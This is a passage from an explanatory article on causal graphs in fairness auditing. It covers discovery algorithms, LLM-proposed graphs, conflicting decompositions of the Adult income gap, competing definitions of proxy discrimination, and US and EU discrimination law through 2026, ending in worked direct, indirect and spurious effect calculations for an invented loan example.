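PC relies on the Markov assumption, which holds that once a variable's direct causes are known, the variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect. This assumption lets an analyst read independences off a graph. PC also needs the converse, faithfulness, which requires that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies.

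Faithfulness fails when two effects cancel out. Suppose loan officers give Black applicants a few extra points, exactly enough to make up for lower average incomes, so that approval rates are equal. Race affects approval both directly and through income, but race and approval are independent. PC deletes the line between them in its first round of tests, so the direct effect disappears from the graph. This case is plausible in fairness work, because a bank that deliberately equalised its approval rates would produce the same pattern. Kilbertus and colleagues also point out that faithfulness violations arise naturally when people design predictors.

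Their proof about the limits of the joint distribution, mentioned earlier, rests on such a coincidence. In their example, A and the label Y are each either 1 or −1, and there are two features, X₁ and X₂, of which only X₁ is justified. The first graph contains the path A → X₁ → Y:

- When A is 1, X₁ comes from a bell curve centred on 2 with probability 88%, and otherwise from one centred on 0. When A is −1, the centres are −2 and 0.
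- Y is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2X₁)).
- X₂ is X₁ − A.

The second graph contains the path A → Y → X₂, and A also affects X₁ directly:

- Y is 1 with probability 88% when A is 1, and 12% when A is −1.
- X₂ is Y plus bell-shaped noise.
- X₁ is A + X₂.

The two sets of equations produce the same joint distribution, and in both cases the best score for predicting Y equals X₁. In the first graph, the predictor gets this score from X₁ itself, so A influences the prediction only through a justified feature. In the second, the predictor gets it by adding A to X₂, so A influences the prediction both directly and through Y and X₂, and neither path contains a justified feature. The same score is therefore discriminatory under the second graph but not under the first. Faithfulness would rule out this example, because the second graph has an arrow from A to Y even though Y is independent of A given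 X₁. But we can't tell from the data whether faithfulness holds.

Finally, PC assumes that no unrecorded variable affects two of the recorded ones. Suppose parents' wealth affects both income and approval in the bank example, but the bank doesn't record it. Income is then also a collider between age and parents' wealth. No comparison separates age from approval any more, so PC keeps the line between them, and its graph may show direct discrimination by age.

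Even when all the assumptions hold, someone has to decide how weak an association must be to count as zero. PC deletes a line when a statistical test fails to detect an association, so in a small dataset it can delete a real but weak direct effect. A missing arrow therefore doesn't prove that there was no direct discrimination.

### Adding knowledge and relaxing the assumptions

The easiest knowledge to add is order in time. The analyst sorts the variables into tiers and forbids arrows from a later tier to an earlier one. Putting race first, income second and approval third reduces the six equivalent graphs above to one. Tiers don't rule out any arrows between variables in the same tier, such as sex and age, or hours worked and income.

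Other algorithms replace some of PC's assumptions. FCI, or Fast Causal Inference, allows for hidden common causes. It can draw a two-headed arrow where it finds evidence of one, and it marks any arrow end that cannot be determined from the data, so its graphs are usually less definite. GES adds and deletes arrows to improve a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. LiNGAM can orient every arrow if all the effects are linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve. In the simulation by Binkytė and colleagues, LiNGAM recovered the true graph when the noise was uniform but not when it was bell-shaped.

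An analyst may not need the whole graph. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) sort the features in a partly directed graph into those A affects in every equivalent graph, those it affects in none, and those it affects in only some. They prove that the last group is empty if nothing in the graph affects A. They applied this to the records of 395 school pupils, with sex as A, and found that sex affected four features: time spent studying, going out with friends, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. The result depends on the data having no hidden common causes and no selection. It also shows only which features sex affects, not how strongly.

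Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, add the model's prediction to such a graph, with an arrow from every feature. These arrows are safe to add because the model's builder knows what goes into it. They then work out when the analyst can still calculate an effect despite the remaining plain lines.

Local discovery narrows the search further. If we only need to know whether A directly affects Y, and Y comes last in time, we only have to find the direct causes of Y and check whether A is among them. Binkytė and colleagues recommend developing methods that focus on the part of the graph around the protected attribute. Such methods run fewer tests but depend on similar assumptions.

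Researchers have also used language models to propose causal arrows based on the variables' names and descriptions, and Zanna and Sano (2025) developed a version for fairness work. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, tested three methods. One queries the model about each pair of variables separately, and another works outward from one variable at a time. Their own method generates several complete graphs, merges the best ones and has the model edit the result.

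The fairness test used a graph of Alzheimer's disease with 11 variables and 19 arrows, in which sex affects a cognitive score only through brain volume. Each of the three methods was run five times. The paper's own method gave the most accurate graphs overall, but the conclusion about sex was wrong in all five of its runs, and in 12 of the 15 runs across all methods. In four of its five runs, the graph had no arrows from sex, so the estimated effect was zero. The cause was often the editing step, in which the model was instructed to remove weakly justified arrows. When asked about pairs of variables, the model added a false direct arrow from sex to the score in four of five runs, and in one of those four the estimated effect had the wrong sign.

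The language model was GPT-4o-mini from July 2024, which is far weaker than today's models, so its error rate is little evidence of how a current model would perform. PC and two other conventional algorithms, working from 100 records, also missed the effect. A graph from any method can have most of its arrows right and still lack the one the audit depends on. Checking by hand which arrows should go into and out of A takes little time and would have exposed the missing ones.

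### How much the graphs disagree

Binkytė and colleagues ran several causal discovery algorithms on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. They used five variables: race, sex, age, number of prior offences, and whether the person committed a violent crime within two years. PC and FCI drew an arrow from race to reoffending. GES did not, and neither did the method Bonchi and colleagues developed for finding discrimination. An auditor who treats any direct effect as discrimination would therefore find it with some algorithms and not with others.

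The estimated total effect of race also varied in size, from 0.050 to 0.125, where 0.1 means a difference of ten percentage points. Binkytė and colleagues also calculated the indirect effect along paths that avoid prior offences, which they treated as justified. With one PC graph, this effect was 0.096, to the disadvantage of non-white defendants. Reversing the arrow between race and age changed it to −0.064, in their favour.

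Some of this range comes from graphs that no one would draw by hand. The figure of 0.096 requires race to affect both a defendant's age and sex. A person would put age and sex in C, but PC could not return that graph because arrows from both into race would form a new collider, which the independence tests had ruled out. Only FCI allowed age and sex in C, and that graph gave the lowest total effect, 0.050. The groups probably differ in age and sex because of who gets arrested, and PC cannot represent that kind of link.

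Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*, learned six causal graphs, two for each of three datasets. Graphs from the same dataset shared only 30% to 50% of their arrows, and all six had just 14 arrows in common, out of an average of 138 each. This overlap is easy to misread because the graphs describe machine-learning models rather than applicants or defendants. The 46 variables include measures of a model's accuracy, fairness and resistance to attack, along with the methods used to repair it. The paired graphs also concern different protected attributes, such as sex and race, so some of the differences between them may be real.

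To check the graphs' quality, six doctoral students reviewed parts of them and judged between 2% and 10% of the arrows wrong. It is hard to know how reliable these judgments are, because the students were reviewing graphs that the algorithm had already drawn, and many of the arrows joined technical measures whose relationships are far from obvious. Asking a loan officer to approve a finished graph could likewise create false confidence. It would be better to ask the officer which variables affect which others before showing any of the algorithm's output.

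Combining knowledge with data seems to work better than using data alone. Cohausz, in *Causal Graphs and Fairness in Machine Learning*, adapted discovery algorithms to use background knowledge that is naturally available in fairness problems. This made both the graphs and the fairness assessments based on them more accurate. The finding fits the COMPAS results, where the most extreme estimate depended on race affecting age and sex, which an analyst could have ruled out in advance.

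### Sex and income in the Adult data

The effect of these choices is easiest to see in Adult, a dataset drawn from the 1994 US census, because several teams have used different graphs to split the same income gap between men and women. The usual task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and men are roughly 20 percentage points more likely than women to do so. No single employer sets these incomes, so a direct effect here would not show that a particular employer discriminated.

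In *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017) used the PC algorithm to learn a causal graph of 11 variables. They reduced every variable to two categories because the running time grows exponentially with the number of variables and categories. They put sex, age, race and native country in the first tier, education and marital status in the second, and everything else, including income, in the third. They assumed that nothing affects sex, so the whole income gap between men and women counts as an effect of sex. Marital status was the only feature they regarded as unjustified. The direct effect was 0.025, below their threshold of 0.05, and the effect through marital status was 0.175, so they concluded that there was significant indirect discrimination but no direct discrimination.

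Mahajan's *CausalFairnessInAction*, a 2025 Amazon paper introducing a software package, used the standard fairness model and found nearly the reverse. The direct effect accounted for 0.165 of the 0.203 gap, the indirect effect for 0.039, and the spurious effect for none. She names years of education and occupation as mediators. Her graph also has an arrow from country of residence to gender, copied from an earlier study. The arrow makes little sense, but it did no visible harm because the spurious effect was zero.

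Berarducci and colleagues analysed the data twice with the same program. First, they treated education as a confounder and weekly hours as a mediator, and found that about 16 points of a 19-point gap were direct. Then they treated native country and "relationship" (a person's position in the household) as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators. This time, 97% of the gap was spurious and the direct effect was slightly negative.

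| Analysis | Role of marriage in the graph | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Mediator | 0.025 | 0.175 (through marital status only) | None, by assumption |
| Mahajan | Not among the named mediators | 0.165 | 0.039 | 0.000 |
| Berarducci and colleagues, first example | Left out | About 0.16 | Small | Small |
| Berarducci and colleagues, second example | Confounder, through "relationship" | −0.005 | 0.010 | 0.168 |

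In every row, one part accounts for between 16 and 18 points, and which part it is depends largely on how the graph treats marriage. Those points are indirect when marital status is a mediator, spurious when household position is a confounder, and direct when the graph contains neither. Mahajan therefore overstates her result when she says that simply being a woman lowers the predicted chance of a high income, because her direct effect includes every influence of sex that does not pass through the mediators in her graph.

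The figure of 0.175 covers only paths that contain marital status, so neither of the two numbers from Zhang and colleagues includes an effect that runs from sex through occupation to income without involving marriage. Their method does not always produce larger indirect effects than direct ones. In the 2001 Dutch census, with occupation as the outcome, they found a direct effect of 0.220 and an effect through marital status of only 0.001.

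Differences in data preparation probably explain much less of the reversal. Reducing education to two categories hides differences within each category, and any effect that passes through those differences tends to show up as direct. This should have raised the direct effect that Zhang and colleagues found, but theirs was the small one. Mahajan analysed the predictions of a logistic regression and the others analysed recorded income, but the gaps were about the same size.

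Data preparation can still decide whether an arrow appears. Binkytė and colleagues also ran PC on Adult, with the same threshold for the independence tests, but they used seven variables and did not report reducing them to two categories. Their graph had no arrow from sex to income, so the direct effect was exactly zero. The number of records may matter too. Zhang and colleagues report using 65,123 records, although the full dataset has 48,842. Their total is one more than twice the 32,561 records that Binkytė and colleagues used. If some records appeared twice, weak associations would have seemed better established than they were, and PC would have deleted too few lines.

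Analysts who agree that marital status is a mediator can still disagree about what the indirect effect means. Binkytė and colleagues treated marital status as an unjustified mediator and education as a justified one, and counted any path that included education as justified. In one of the PC graphs, sex affected education, and education affected marital status. The unjustified indirect effect was −0.003 and the justified one was 0.132. In a GES graph that gave age the same role, the only indirect path ran through marital status alone, so the unjustified effect was 0.119 and the justified one was zero. Because GES found no path from sex to education, an indirect effect of similar size was counted as unjustified instead of justified.

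Marriage has no convincing role in any of the table's four rows. "Relationship" is a particularly poor confounder because its categories include husband and wife. Adjusting for it means comparing men and women who are both husbands, or both wives, and the data contain almost no such pairs. The spurious effect of 0.168 therefore depends largely on comparisons that the data can't support.

Treating marital status as an ordinary mediator is also doubtful. In the Adult dataset, a much larger share of men than of women are married. Nearly every American marriage in 1994 joined one man and one woman, so sex could not have had such a large effect on marriage in the population as a whole. Much of the difference must come from which people were included in the dataset. If sex, marriage and earnings all affected inclusion, then inclusion is a collider, and the association between sex and marriage is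 partly a product of selection. Neither the drawn graphs nor the learned ones contain a node for selection. Treating either 0.175 or 0.165 as an effect of sex on income would first require finding out how the records were chosen.

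## Deciding which paths count as discrimination

Even if an analyst had the correct graph for the Adult data and knew how sex affects income through marital status, the analyst would still have to decide whether that effect is acceptable. That decision depends on a norm, which may be a statute, a court ruling or a bank's own policy, and people who agree about every arrow in the graph can disagree about the norm. In the formal methods, someone expresses this decision by labeling the variables.

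### Labels for variables and paths

Kilbertus and colleagues define two labels for features, each with its own criterion for discrimination. One label is "resolving variable", here called a justified feature, which A influences in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. A prediction shows *unresolved discrimination* if a path of arrows leads from A to it without passing through a justified feature. They describe this as a sceptic's view, which objects to every path unless it contains a justified feature.

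The other label, "proxy", is for a variable that A influences and that the analyst thinks should not affect the prediction. A prediction shows *potential proxy discrimination* if a chain of arrows leads from A through a proxy to the prediction. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the benevolent viewpoint because it accepts every other path.

Suppose a bank's analyst labels income as justified and postcode as a proxy, and leaves credit history unlabelled. A sceptic objects to the path race → credit history → Ŷ because no feature on it is justified, while a benevolent analyst accepts it because it contains no proxy. In a database with hundreds of unlabelled columns, the default treatment of those columns can matter more than any single label. The two also disagree about race → postcode → income → Ŷ, a path that exists if where people live affects the jobs they can get. The sceptic accepts this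 path because income is justified, but the benevolent analyst objects because postcode is a proxy.

The teams that analysed the Adult data disagreed in much the same way. Zhang, Wu and Wu call features that a decision-maker cannot objectively justify using "redlining attributes", and count every path through such a feature as indirect discrimination. Binkytė and colleagues accepted every path that included education. The path from sex through education and marital status to income is therefore discriminatory under the first rule but justified under the second.

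A direct arrow from race to Ŷ is unresolved discrimination but not potential proxy discrimination, because the path contains no proxy. A model whose only input was race would therefore pass the benevolent test, so the test makes sense only alongside a separate ban on using race itself.

Kilbertus and colleagues drop the word "potential" when they define proxy discrimination by an intervention. If P is the proxy, a model is free of proxy discrimination when, for all values p and p′,

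Pr(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = Pr(Ŷ | do(P = p′)).

A model passes the test for proxy discrimination if intervening to change everyone's postcode would leave the distribution of scores unchanged. A linear example shows why this differs from leaving postcode out of the model. Postcode P is coded as a number, and savings X depend on race A and postcode: X = αA + βP + noise. The score is Ŷ = λ₁P + λ₂X, so raising P by one unit changes the score by λ₁ + λ₂β. Deleting postcode from the model sets λ₁ to zero, but the effect through savings, λ₂β, remains. A model that keeps postcode can pass if λ₁ = −λ₂β, because the two effects then cancel.

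Plečko and Bareinboim use the legal term "business necessity" for the variables whose effects an analyst chooses to excuse. In their standard fairness model, these can be the mediators, the confounders, both or neither. The direct effect must be zero in every case. If only the mediators are excused, the indirect effect may be any size, but the spurious effect must be zero. This limits the debate to four options, but an analyst can't excuse income without also excusing postcode, because both are mediators.

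Applying the legal test takes more than labelling a node "justified". In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer lending, restates the test that applied to credit until July 2026. A neutral practice that disproportionately hurt one group could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need and the lender could not meet that need equally well in a less harmful way. Income is relevant to repayment, but a very high minimum income could still fail the test if a lower one would protect the bank just as well. Labelling the income node "justified" would permit both minimums.

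The same feature can be justified for one purpose but not for another. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which established disparate impact in US law, the company required a high-school diploma for some jobs. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues note in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) that the diploma had little to do with competence in those jobs.

### When postcode is a proxy for race

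Nearly everyone condemns proxy discrimination, but Tschantz (2022) found in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that writers use the term to mean quite different things. He contrasts "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending", which describes an association, with "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race", which describes what a model does.

The loosest definition counts anything correlated with race as a proxy for race, so postcode is a proxy in any segregated city, whether or not the bank uses it. Tschantz warns that association can be measured in so many ways that an auditor could keep trying measures until a great many features counted as proxies.

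Datta and colleagues also require that the feature influence the output. In their example, two postcodes are mostly white and two are mostly Black. A bank that lends only in the two white postcodes is using a proxy for race, but a bank that lends in one white and one Black postcode, perhaps because both are suburbs, is not, since suburb and race are unrelated here. They therefore examine the calculations inside the model rather than its input columns, and look for one where the result predicts race and race predicts the result.

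In another example, a more devious bank sorts applicants by white and Black postcodes, then hides this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and would probably decline. Its offers are then unrelated to race, so an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs could easily confuse it with the suburban lender. Anyone who can read the model can still find the sorting step.

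This method needs no causal graph, but it doesn't determine whether using the proxy is wrong. Datta and colleagues leave that to a person or rule outside the method, which they call a normative judgement oracle. They mention that US law did not treat a voluntary trait such as hairstyle as a proxy, no matter how closely it correlated with race. Many states have since banned discrimination based on hairstyle, though its correlation with race has presumably not changed.

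The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz call a feature a proxy if it helps predict the outcome because the protected attribute itself has a causal link to that outcome. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) explain this definition with causal graphs in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*. For example, an insurer might use membership of a patient support group to predict the costs of Huntington's disease, because membership reveals who has the gene. Now suppose that education widens people's vocabulary and weakens their religious belief. A hiring model that rewards a wide vocabulary will then disadvantage religious applicants, but Prince and Schwarcz would not call vocabulary a proxy for religion, because the model is using it to detect education.

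Whether postcode is a proxy for race depends on the label. If the label records the decisions of officers who refused applicants for being Black, postcode helps predict it by revealing race, so it is a proxy. If the label is default, and people of every race defaulted in districts where a factory closed, postcode is not a proxy, even if most of those districts are majority Black. Real postcodes probably predict for both reasons, so often only a proportion of their predictive power will come from revealing race.

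A rough check is to retrain the model with race as an extra input and see whether it stops using postcode. Tschantz calls it "substitution" when a model uses a proxy because it cannot use the attribute. But he points out that some methods, such as ridge regression, use every feature correlated with the outcome. These methods would keep postcode even if it was useful only for revealing race.

Kilbertus and colleagues require a proxy to be a descendant of the protected attribute A in the graph, meaning that A affects it. Postcode qualifies if race affects where people live. But race and postcode could instead have a common cause, such as the country a family came from, which affects both how others classify the family's race and where the family settled. Postcode would then reveal race just as well, but it would not count as a proxy. Weerts and colleagues draw both graphs and note that only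 one meets the definition. This is a serious gap for an audit, because a model can use either kind of link.

The same definition is too broad in another respect. Once someone labels postcode a proxy, even the suburban lender fails the intervention test, because moving an applicant from a white suburb to a white inner-city district changes the decision.

| What the model does | Datta and colleagues | Prince and Schwarcz | Kilbertus and colleagues |
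|---|---|---|---|
| Copies officers who refused Black applicants; race affects postcode | Proxy | Proxy | Proxy, if labelled |
| Avoids mostly Black districts where a factory closed; race affects postcode | Proxy, possibly excusable | Not a proxy | Proxy, if labelled |
| Lends in one white and one Black suburb; race affects postcode | Not a proxy | Not a proxy | Proxy, if labelled |
| Copies the same officers; race and postcode share a cause | Proxy | Proxy | Not a proxy |

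Tschantz does not choose between competing definitions of proxy discrimination, but breaks the idea into seven elements. Four are relations between two variables: postcode can reveal race, postcode affects the score, race itself does not affect the score, and scores differ by race. The other three are causal links between such relations: the use of postcode causes the racial gap, the model uses postcode because it reveals race, and the model uses postcode because race is unavailable. The more of these elements are present, the better the term "proxy discrimination" fits.

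His list works well as a set of questions for an auditor. The factory case has the first five elements but not the last two, so a bank can defend it as a judgement about local jobs, though it may still have to show that the judgement was necessary. The bank can't use that defence when the labels are officers' past refusals and all seven elements hold. Prince and Schwarcz's question is the most useful of the three for training data made of human decisions, but it also depends most on having the right graph.

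### Effects and legal categories

The usual legal reading treats the direct effect as disparate treatment and the rest of the gap as disparate impact. This works in simple cases. An officer who refuses people because they are Black produces a direct effect, and a high minimum income may produce an indirect one.

Redlining does not fit a rule that equates direct discrimination with the direct effect of race. Lenders denied services to whole neighbourhoods that they considered risky because of the residents' race. If the graph includes postcode as a mediator, the direct effect may be zero, since the lender would also have refused a white applicant from the same street. US law nevertheless treats the deliberate use of a proxy as disparate treatment. This classification depends on the lender's purpose, which the graph does not include as a variable.

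In the EU, a path through a mediator can be direct discrimination even if nobody had a discriminatory purpose. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination. The path runs from sex through pregnancy to refusal, so a causal analyst would call the effect indirect. Every candidate for the job was a woman, so men's and women's hiring rates could not be compared. As Weerts and colleagues explain, the Court regarded pregnancy as inextricably linked to sex. The legal classification matters because an EU employer can justify indirect discrimination with a proportionate business reason but can hardly ever justify direct discrimination.

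The United States changed its legal classification of pregnancy discrimination although the causal facts stayed the same. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a company's disability plan could exclude pregnancy without discriminating by sex. Two years later Congress amended Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to count pregnancy discrimination as sex discrimination.

Some direct effects are lawful. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits age discrimination against applicants, but it allows a statistically sound credit-scoring system to consider age as long as the system doesn't count old age against an applicant. In a causal graph of such a system, an arrow runs directly from age to the score. This contradicts the common view among computer scientists that nothing can justify a direct effect.

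A disparate impact claim does not require race to have a causal effect on the outcome. Datta and colleagues point out that the first step is to show an association between group and outcome. A racial gap caused by stricter bank branches in one region is spurious in the graph, but a court could still ask the bank to justify the strictness.

An omitted column can also inflate the estimated direct effect, whatever the lender intended. The causal terms describe which variables an effect passes through, while the legal terms depend on purpose, justification and, in Europe, how closely a feature matches a protected group. An estimate can be evidence on some of these points, but it can't replace a legal finding on them.

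### US credit law after July 2026

American lenders now have much more reason to care how a court classifies an effect. A CFPB rule published on 22 April 2026 and in force since 21 July removes disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977 the regulation had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit, but it now states that the Act provides no such test.

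The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court found disparate-impact liability in the Fair Housing Act partly because that law forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, which refers to results. The credit law forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and has no such phrase. Opponents replied that the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans has no such phrase either, yet the Court read it as covering disparate impact. The CFPB answers that this section is accompanied by an exemption for property appraisers, which would be pointless if the section didn't cover disparate impact. Opponents also cited a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts were free to consider the effects of a creditor's practices.

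Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. The Supreme Court has never decided whether disparate-impact liability applies to credit, and courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. A judge could therefore still rule that the Act itself imposes this liability.

Under the rule's new official comment, a neutral criterion that functions as a proxy still violates the Act, but only if someone "designed or applied" it intending to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic. Deliberate redlining therefore remains illegal. The comment does not seem to cover a training algorithm that gives weight to postcode because postcode predicts the officers' old refusals, if nobody at the bank intended this. A model could then lawfully repeat a pattern that was unlawful when the officers produced it, even though this is the clearest case of a proxy in the table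 above.

Many commenters argued that intent is especially hard to prove when a model makes the decisions. The CFPB replied that proxies and pretexts remain unlawful, that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and so limit access to credit, and that in any case Congress had made the choice.

The rule is less clear about a bank that keeps using postcode after its own causal analysis shows that postcode is useful only because it reveals race. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. That definition favours the bank. But when the CFPB discusses punitive damages in the same rule, it describes even reckless disregard for the law as a form of intentional behaviour, and the applicants' lawyer would surely cite that description. Unfortunately,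 a bank may conclude that it is safer not to run such an analysis.

Some industry commenters wanted the CFPB to state that statistical imbalances alone cannot prove disparate treatment, but it declined and left the question to the courts. Another industry commenter thought that some evidence from disparate-impact cases could still help to prove disparate treatment. A path analysis might therefore be evidence of motive, for example if it showed that a feature improved predictions almost entirely by revealing race.

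Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. Two nonprofits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, filed the first in the District of Columbia on 27 May 2026. Their co-plaintiffs are BLDS, which does statistical analysis for lenders and others, and the software company SolasAI, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to the statute and procedurally defective. They also challenge the appointment of the CFPB's acting director, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026).

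The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on 29 October in the federal court for Massachusetts (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). No ruling in either case had been reported by early December.

Mortgages are different because the Fair Housing Act also applies to them, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Act covers disparate impact. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation. But the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group whose lawyers are acting in the Massachusetts case, maintains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that borrowers can still sue under the Fair Housing Act itself. If a bank uses postcode in the same way in its mortgage and credit-card models, a federal disparate-impact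 claim is secure against the mortgage model but doubtful against the credit-card model.

### Employment, the states and Europe

No agency can remove disparate-impact liability from employment law by rewriting a regulation, because the Supreme Court read it into Title VII in *Griggs* and Congress wrote the burdens of proof into the statute in 1991. But the executive branch can decline to enforce it. Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, commits the government to eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", and NCLC notes that the order directs agencies to drop the concept from their guidance, regulation and enforcement. Private parties can still sue, as they have sued the hiring-software company Workday.

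In hiring, an indirect effect on a protected group still creates legal risk, but applicants must find that effect, and they can't see the model or the training data. They would need a court to order disclosure before anyone could draw a causal graph.

Several states are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. Maryland wrote discriminatory effects into its fair housing law in May 2026. In September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on lending, employment and other fields, affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, according to Smith (2026) in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

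New Jersey has had disparate-impact rules since late 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to block them. Its lawyers call the rules the "most expansive and aggressive" in the country (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The association argues that the rules push lenders into race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

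The CFPB makes a similar argument. It fears that lenders will balance outcomes by race to avoid liability, and it says that even testing policies for racial disparities adds to the pressure to do so. Opponents objected that the proposed rule gave no example of a lender balancing outcomes this way. The argument is stronger against a bank that sets different cutoffs by race than against one that drops a feature for everyone because it found that the feature does little except reveal race. Still, a court that accepted the broader version of the argument might discourage banks from measuring this at all.

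EU law prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination, so a case against a bank can continue after an effect is classified as indirect, though the bank may then try to justify the effect. In a US credit card case, that classification may end the case. Weerts and colleagues propose two tests, based on Tschantz's elements, for extending *Dekker* to algorithms. The model must contain a criterion inextricably linked to the protected attribute, and it must apply that criterion to someone's disadvantage. The criterion could be a combination of features whose link to the attribute the developers never noticed.

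Postcode would probably fail the first test, since even a segregated district has residents from other groups. But Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth had earlier identified a second kind of direct discrimination in EU case law, in which the protected attribute influences a decision-maker's reasoning, consciously or not. Treating a neighbourhood differently can be direct discrimination of this kind. In *CHEZ* (2015), a shopkeeper who was not Roma herself complained about a Bulgarian electricity company that had placed meters at least six metres up in a mostly Roma district, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to ethnic origin, and otherwise could be indirect discrimination unless the company justified it.

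That second kind is hard to apply to a model, which does not reason in the relevant way, so Weerts and colleagues set it aside. One could look for it in the training labels instead. If ethnicity influenced loan officers, consciously or not, the labels record direct discrimination, and a claimant might argue that the model continues it, though it is unknown whether a European court would agree.

The EU's AI Act classes credit-scoring and hiring systems as high-risk and will impose further duties on them from December 2027, a date set by an amendment in force since July 2026 that postponed those duties. Until then, a European applicant who suspects that a model uses a proxy has to rely mainly on ordinary discrimination law. The applicant will want the path through postcode to count as direct rather than indirect discrimination, and the bank will want the opposite.

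## Computing the direct, indirect and spurious parts of a gap

Once an analyst has a graph and has decided which of its paths are acceptable, the next step is to calculate how many points of the gap each path accounts for. The calculation is easiest to follow for an invented bank whose loan officers decide by a known rule, because we know what answer the formulas should give.

### A loan example with a known answer

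Half of the bank's applicants are Black and half are white. Race affects income and postcode, and all three affect approval. A postcode is "adverse" if the officers mark down applicants who live there.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse postcode | 20% | 70% |
| High income | 60% | 40% |

There are no confounders, and within each group income is independent of postcode. A white applicant with a low income and a good postcode has a 50% chance of approval. A high income adds 30 percentage points, an adverse postcode takes away 20, and being Black takes away 5. The approval rates are:

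- White: 0.50 + (0.30 × 0.60) − (0.20 × 0.20) = 0.64
- Black: 0.50 + (0.30 × 0.40) − (0.20 × 0.70) − 0.05 = 0.43

The gap is 21 points, of which 5 are the direct penalty for being Black. The share of applicants with a high income is 20 points larger in the white group, so income accounts for 0.30 × 20 = 6 points. The share with an adverse postcode is 50 points larger in the Black group, so postcode accounts for 0.20 × 50 = 10 points.

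### Defining the effects

The definitions use symbols for decisions that the bank never made. The letter b stands for Black and w for white. Y(w) is the decision an applicant would receive if white, and M(w) is the income and postcode the applicant would have if white. Y(w, M(b)) is the decision an applicant would receive if the officers treated them as white but they had the income and postcode they would have if Black. E[…] is an average, which for a yes-or-no decision is the approval rate. A vertical bar restricts the average to one group, so E[Y | b] is the approval rate of the Black applicants.

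- Total gap, or "total variation": E[Y | w] − E[Y | b]
- Total effect: E[Y(w)] − E[Y(b)]
- Natural direct effect, NDE(b→w): E[Y(w, M(b))] − E[Y(b)]
- Natural indirect effect, NIE(b→w): E[Y(b, M(w))] − E[Y(b)]

In the example, Y(w, M(b)) removes the 5-point penalty and leaves income and postcode as they are for Black applicants, which gives an approval rate of 48%. The natural direct effect is 48 − 43 = 5 points. Y(b, M(w)) keeps the penalty and changes income and postcode to what they would be if the applicants were white, which gives 59%, so the natural indirect effect is 59 − 43 = 16 points.

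The total effect equals the gap here only because there are no confounders. An intervention on race removes any arrow into race, so a common cause such as region cannot contribute to the total effect. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) makes this point about medical-style treatment effects, and adds that a spurious part appears only when the analyst compares groups as observed, without intervening.

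Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, wanted measures that would add up to the observed gap. They imagine a company that hires on education alone, in a society where education weakens religious belief. The company hires every non-believer and no believers. Changing an applicant's religion would change nothing, so the total, direct and indirect effects are all zero, and the whole gap is spurious. (The company's records could not establish this by themselves, because they would contain no educated believers and no uneducated non-believers to compare.)

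Their solution is to start with one group and change one thing at a time until its approval rate matches the other group's. To see how this works, add a confounder to the loan example. Branches in one region approve 10 points fewer applicants of either race, and 60% of the Black applicants live there but only 30% of the white ones. Region has no bearing on income or on whether a postcode is adverse. The approval rates fall to 37% and 61%, a gap of 24 points. The steps are:

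- 37%: the Black applicants as they are, E[Y | b]
- 42%: the same people if the officers treated them as white, E[Y(w, M(b)) | b]
- 58%: the same people if they also had the incomes and postcodes they would have had as white people, E[Y(w) | b]
- 61%: the white applicants as they are, E[Y | w]

The first step is worth 5 points and is direct. The second is worth 16 and is indirect. The last 3 points are spurious, because they come from comparing different people, who live in different regions, under the same treatment. Zhang and Bareinboim call the three parts counterfactual effects, and define them as follows:

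- DE(b→w | b) = E[Y(w, M(b)) | b] − E[Y | b] = 0.42 − 0.37 = 0.05
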